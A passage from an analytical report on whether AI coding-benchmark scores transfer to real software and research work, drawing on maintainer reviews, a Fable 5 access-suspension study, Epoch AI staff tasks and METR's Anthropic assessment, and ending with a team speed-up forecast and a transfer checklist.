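### From passing tests to accepted code

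Software offers some of the best evidence on transfer, because researchers can compare benchmark results with the judgments of the people responsible for the code. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study by Whitfill and colleagues in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote these changes in attempts at 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

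METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted that rate as a perfect score. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their benchmark score, with a margin of error of about five points.

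Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. The agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the work after criticism. The study therefore measures how well unattended first attempts transfer, and better prompts or a round of feedback might close much of the gap. The study covers a quarter of the benchmark's projects. Its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so "about half" is a poor estimate for the models of late 2026.

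#### A natural experiment with Fable 5

A second study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), measured acceptance in everyday work. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users moved to Opus 4.8. The study used this interruption to compare the same developers with and without Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software repairs, Fable 5 had passed 80.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 had passed 69.2%.

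Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) merged within seven days. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Fable 5 users, to remove the effect of anything that affected everyone on the same dates. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

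The suspension doesn't show whether the 11-point benchmark lead carried over to real work. The merge rate had little room to rise, because the Fable 5 users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. On SWE-Bench Pro, switching from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 cuts the failure rate from 30.8% to 20.0%, or by about 35%. Cutting the 7.3% of unmerged pull requests by the same proportion would raise the merge rate by 2.6 points. Hua's estimate for a pull request that used Fable 5 was 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 8.0, which includes both full transfer (2.6 points) and no transfer (0).

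Hua's second analysis is less consistent with full transfer. It followed 1,208 developers through five model upgrades, and their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2). Developers who upgraded also didn't get significantly more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't (estimated increase 2.4%, interval −4.9% to 10.2%), and this measure, unlike merge rate, has no ceiling. However, the developers chose when to upgrade, so this analysis is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the suspension.

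Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a benchmark lead would matter only on tasks hard enough for the two models to perform differently.

Another reason for caution is that studies differ in who judges the work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The maintainers in Whitfill's study were judging strangers' code for projects they were responsible for. "Merged" therefore means something quite different in the two studies, and a team should ask which kind of reviewer its own work will face.

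### When a benchmark lead carries over

Other results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 show how much the size of a lead can depend on the type of work. One comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent succeeds on a project if people judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, about twice as many as Opus 4.8.

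| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, tasks passed | 69.2% | 80.0% |
| Remote Labor Index, projects of professional quality | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| nanoGPT speedrun, gap closed by the best run | 39% | 82% |

Fable 5 leads on all three, so the ranking has transferred better than the size of the lead. On a fourth test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, it led by only 1.6 points. Hua attributes the small lead largely to safety refusals, which sent one in five of Fable 5's runs to Opus 4.8. A team whose work triggers the same safeguards would also benefit less from using Fable 5.

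#### Epoch AI's staff tasks

Rankings don't always transfer either. Epoch AI tests models on five categories of work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Graders use a rubric based on what Epoch AI expects of an employee, and a score of 100% means it would be fine to automate the task. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

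In November the group tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the tasks and grading stayed the same between rounds, Anthropic's newer model improved by 17 points and OpenAI's didn't improve. The two models were roughly tied on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, so the index would have been little help to someone choosing between them for this kind of work.

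This is probably because the index uses tests with checkable answers, while the staff tasks also require an agent to learn a house style from examples or decide which result matters. In October, the models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, which fits this explanation, but Epoch AI would need scores on many more tasks to confirm it.

The sample is also small and comes from one organisation, and Epoch AI's choice of tasks affects the result. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. If an evaluator removes every task that models master, the models will always fail the ones that remain. The scores are useful for comparing models on unfinished problems, but they understate how much of Epoch AI's work agents can already do.

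An agent that scores 65% doesn't necessarily save 65% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix the faults, and the missing items may be the hardest. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of these submissions if a person had produced them.

### Different tasks within one company

Success rates can vary just as widely within a single company. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) breaks this average down by type of task, reporting success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for complex code that serves trained models to users.

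These figures cover one company's agents over the same period, so the type of task probably explains much of the gap. For another team, the mix of tasks may therefore matter more than the average. If 80% of a team's tasks were monitoring and 20% were model-serving code, the same success rates would give an average of 68%. With the proportions reversed, the average would be 36%, so 46% would be a poor planning figure for either team.

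Even the separate rates may not transfer. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and choose which tasks to give an agent, and people who hand over only suitable work will see a higher success rate than people who hand over everything. The consequences of failure also differ between tasks. Bad code may fail a test within minutes, but an agent that misses a crashed training run can waste a night of computing.

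OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also tracks lines of code changed and the number of experiments. Both can rise without the research improving, for example if agents write longer programs or run unnecessary experiments. An outside team should give more weight to completed tasks, provided it would also consider those tasks complete.

### From a better model to faster research

All these studies test whether an agent's work is good enough. A research manager may care more about how much sooner people finish when they work with an agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a direct test. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster.

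People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 / 4.4). Random assignment is a major strength of this comparison, because in ordinary use people may give their hardest problems to the best model, which makes it look worse than it is.

The figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using AI over not using it. It also depends on the target METR chose. Progress on optimisation tasks usually starts fast and then slows. If the Opus 4.6 group had almost stopped improving after five hours, a slightly better program would be enough to show a large saving in time. People also get immediate feedback when they speed up a script, but not when they choose which experiment to run next month. The pilot is good evidence that the choice of model can matter to people doing this sort of work, but a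 1.8-fold speed-up of a whole research project would be a much bigger claim.

Experiments on ordinary work have found smaller effects. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed data on developers who did some tasks with AI and some without. AI made them 6% faster on average, and 12% faster on tasks where they had predicted it would save substantial time. The developer who gained most was an estimated 25% faster. METR thinks the experiment probably missed the most active users of AI, so the average may understate their gains. The models used are also a year out of date.

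#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic covers a whole company. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining training metrics, staffing, computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

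The main public evidence is a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The interval around this estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

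METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled also relied on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose where redactions affected its findings, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion is better supported than a claim made by a company alone, but harder to test than a result with published logs.

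The finding also concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether open-ended research has sped up by the same amount. There is reason to doubt that it has, because models couldn't design a useful evaluation in METR's own tests.

A doubling of progress is different again from a doubling of each researcher's speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic's researchers would have to be working about ten times faster. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. The argument has three steps:

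1. Capabilities grow through better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. These figures fit a world in which methods normally supply between two-thirds and half of the growth. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. This gives 4 to 9.
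3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

The second step is sensitive to the share of the work of discovery that it assumes labour accounts for. If that share is 70% instead of 50%, speeding up methods 2.5 times takes 3.7 times the labour (2.5 to the power of 1 / 0.7) instead of 6.25 times.

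In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is similar to Cotra's figure but only weakly confirms it. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing. It also cited earlier research showing that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

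None of these multipliers transfers directly to another laboratory. Anthropic has unreleased models and enough computing power to test many ideas. A university group with one shared server might write experiments ten times faster but still wait just as long to run them.

### A forecast for one research team

Suppose a team that studies small language models wants to know how much faster it would work with Fable 5. Its members spend 40% of their time writing and fixing code for experiments, and the rest reading, choosing experiments, interpreting results and writing papers. They start with the model's 80% score on SWE-Bench Pro.

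A naive forecast would assume that the agent takes over 80% of the coding. Work that took 100 hours, 40 of them coding, would then take 68 hours, with 8 for code and 60 for everything else. That would make the team 47% faster (100 / 68).

The benchmark grades solutions with an automated test, but the team needs code that it can trust and build on. If only half of the passing solutions were good enough, as in Whitfill's study, the acceptance rate would be 40%. Fable 5 is much newer than the models in that study, so the team also calculates the rate under a more optimistic assumption, that 90% of passing solutions are usable, and gets 72%.

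The team must also check everything the agent produces. Suppose that checking takes 20% as long as writing the code, and that someone rewrites rejected code from scratch. If a is the acceptance rate, v the cost of checking and c the share of time spent on code, then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − c) + c × (v + 1 − a)]

| Assumption | Acceptance rate | Coding time still needed | Speed-up of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
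| Naive, with no checking | 80% | 20% | 47% |
| Optimistic | 72% | 48% | 26% |
| Pessimistic | 40% | 80% | 9% |

The forecast is now 9–26%, and most of the drop from 47% comes from the grader and the time spent checking. If checking took half as long as writing, the team would be about 4% slower in the pessimistic case. This could realistically happen to experts who know their code well. In early 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down.

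The formula assumes that coding and other work stay in fixed proportion. But the team might choose projects that need more code now that coding takes less time. Under a common economic assumption about how easily one kind of work can replace another, the speed-up is (1 / remaining coding time)^c, and the range becomes 9–34%. If the team is usually waiting for GPUs, it may finish no more experiments than before.

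The team could next run a local trial, giving the agent 20 recent coding tasks and having someone other than the person who prompted it decide whether to accept each result. If that person accepts 12, the acceptance rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. The formula then gives a speed-up of 19%, with a range of 7–32%. This range is no narrower than the first forecast, but it is based on the team's own acceptance rate rather than one measured elsewhere. If 48 of 80 results were accepted, the range would narrow to about 13–26%.

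The team should also time the checking during the trial, because in the forecast formula a ten-point increase in checking time cancels out a ten-point increase in acceptance.

### A checklist for transfer

The first eight conditions in the table concern the original result, and the last two concern the team that wants to use it. "Evidence" means that at least one study has found that results change with the condition, though often in only one field.

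| Condition | What to ask | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Is it the same version, with the same safeguards? | Evidence: on Epoch AI's staff tasks, two models with similar index scores differed by 17 points |
| Scaffold | Will the agent have the same tools, memory and prompts? | Evidence: GPT-5.4 went from 51% to 95% on CORE-Bench in a different scaffold |
| Budget | Will it have as much time, compute and money? | Evidence: Fable 5 made half of its speedrun progress after the first day |
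| Type of task | Is the work similar in kind, and hard enough for the models to differ? | Evidence for kind: OpenAI's 79% and 25%. Plausible for difficulty: Hua's explanation for the flat merge rate |
| Grader | Who decides that the work is good enough, and are they independent? | Evidence: maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests |
| Speed of feedback | How soon will the agent learn that an idea has failed? | Plausible: agents revised their ideas more in the speedrun than in the shadow evaluations, but nobody has varied feedback alone |
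| Environment | Are the instructions, data and software as tidy as in the test? | Some evidence: models did worse on METR's messier tasks, but several kinds of mess varied together |
| Known answers | Could the agent have seen the solution in the original test? | Evidence: newer models in InnovationEval had probably trained on the SDPO paper |
| Users | Do they know the code, and which tasks to hand over? | Some evidence: gains varied between developers and tasks in METR's experiment |
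| Bottlenecks | What will limit the team once this step is faster? | Plausible: it follows from the arithmetic, but none of these studies measured it in a team like this |
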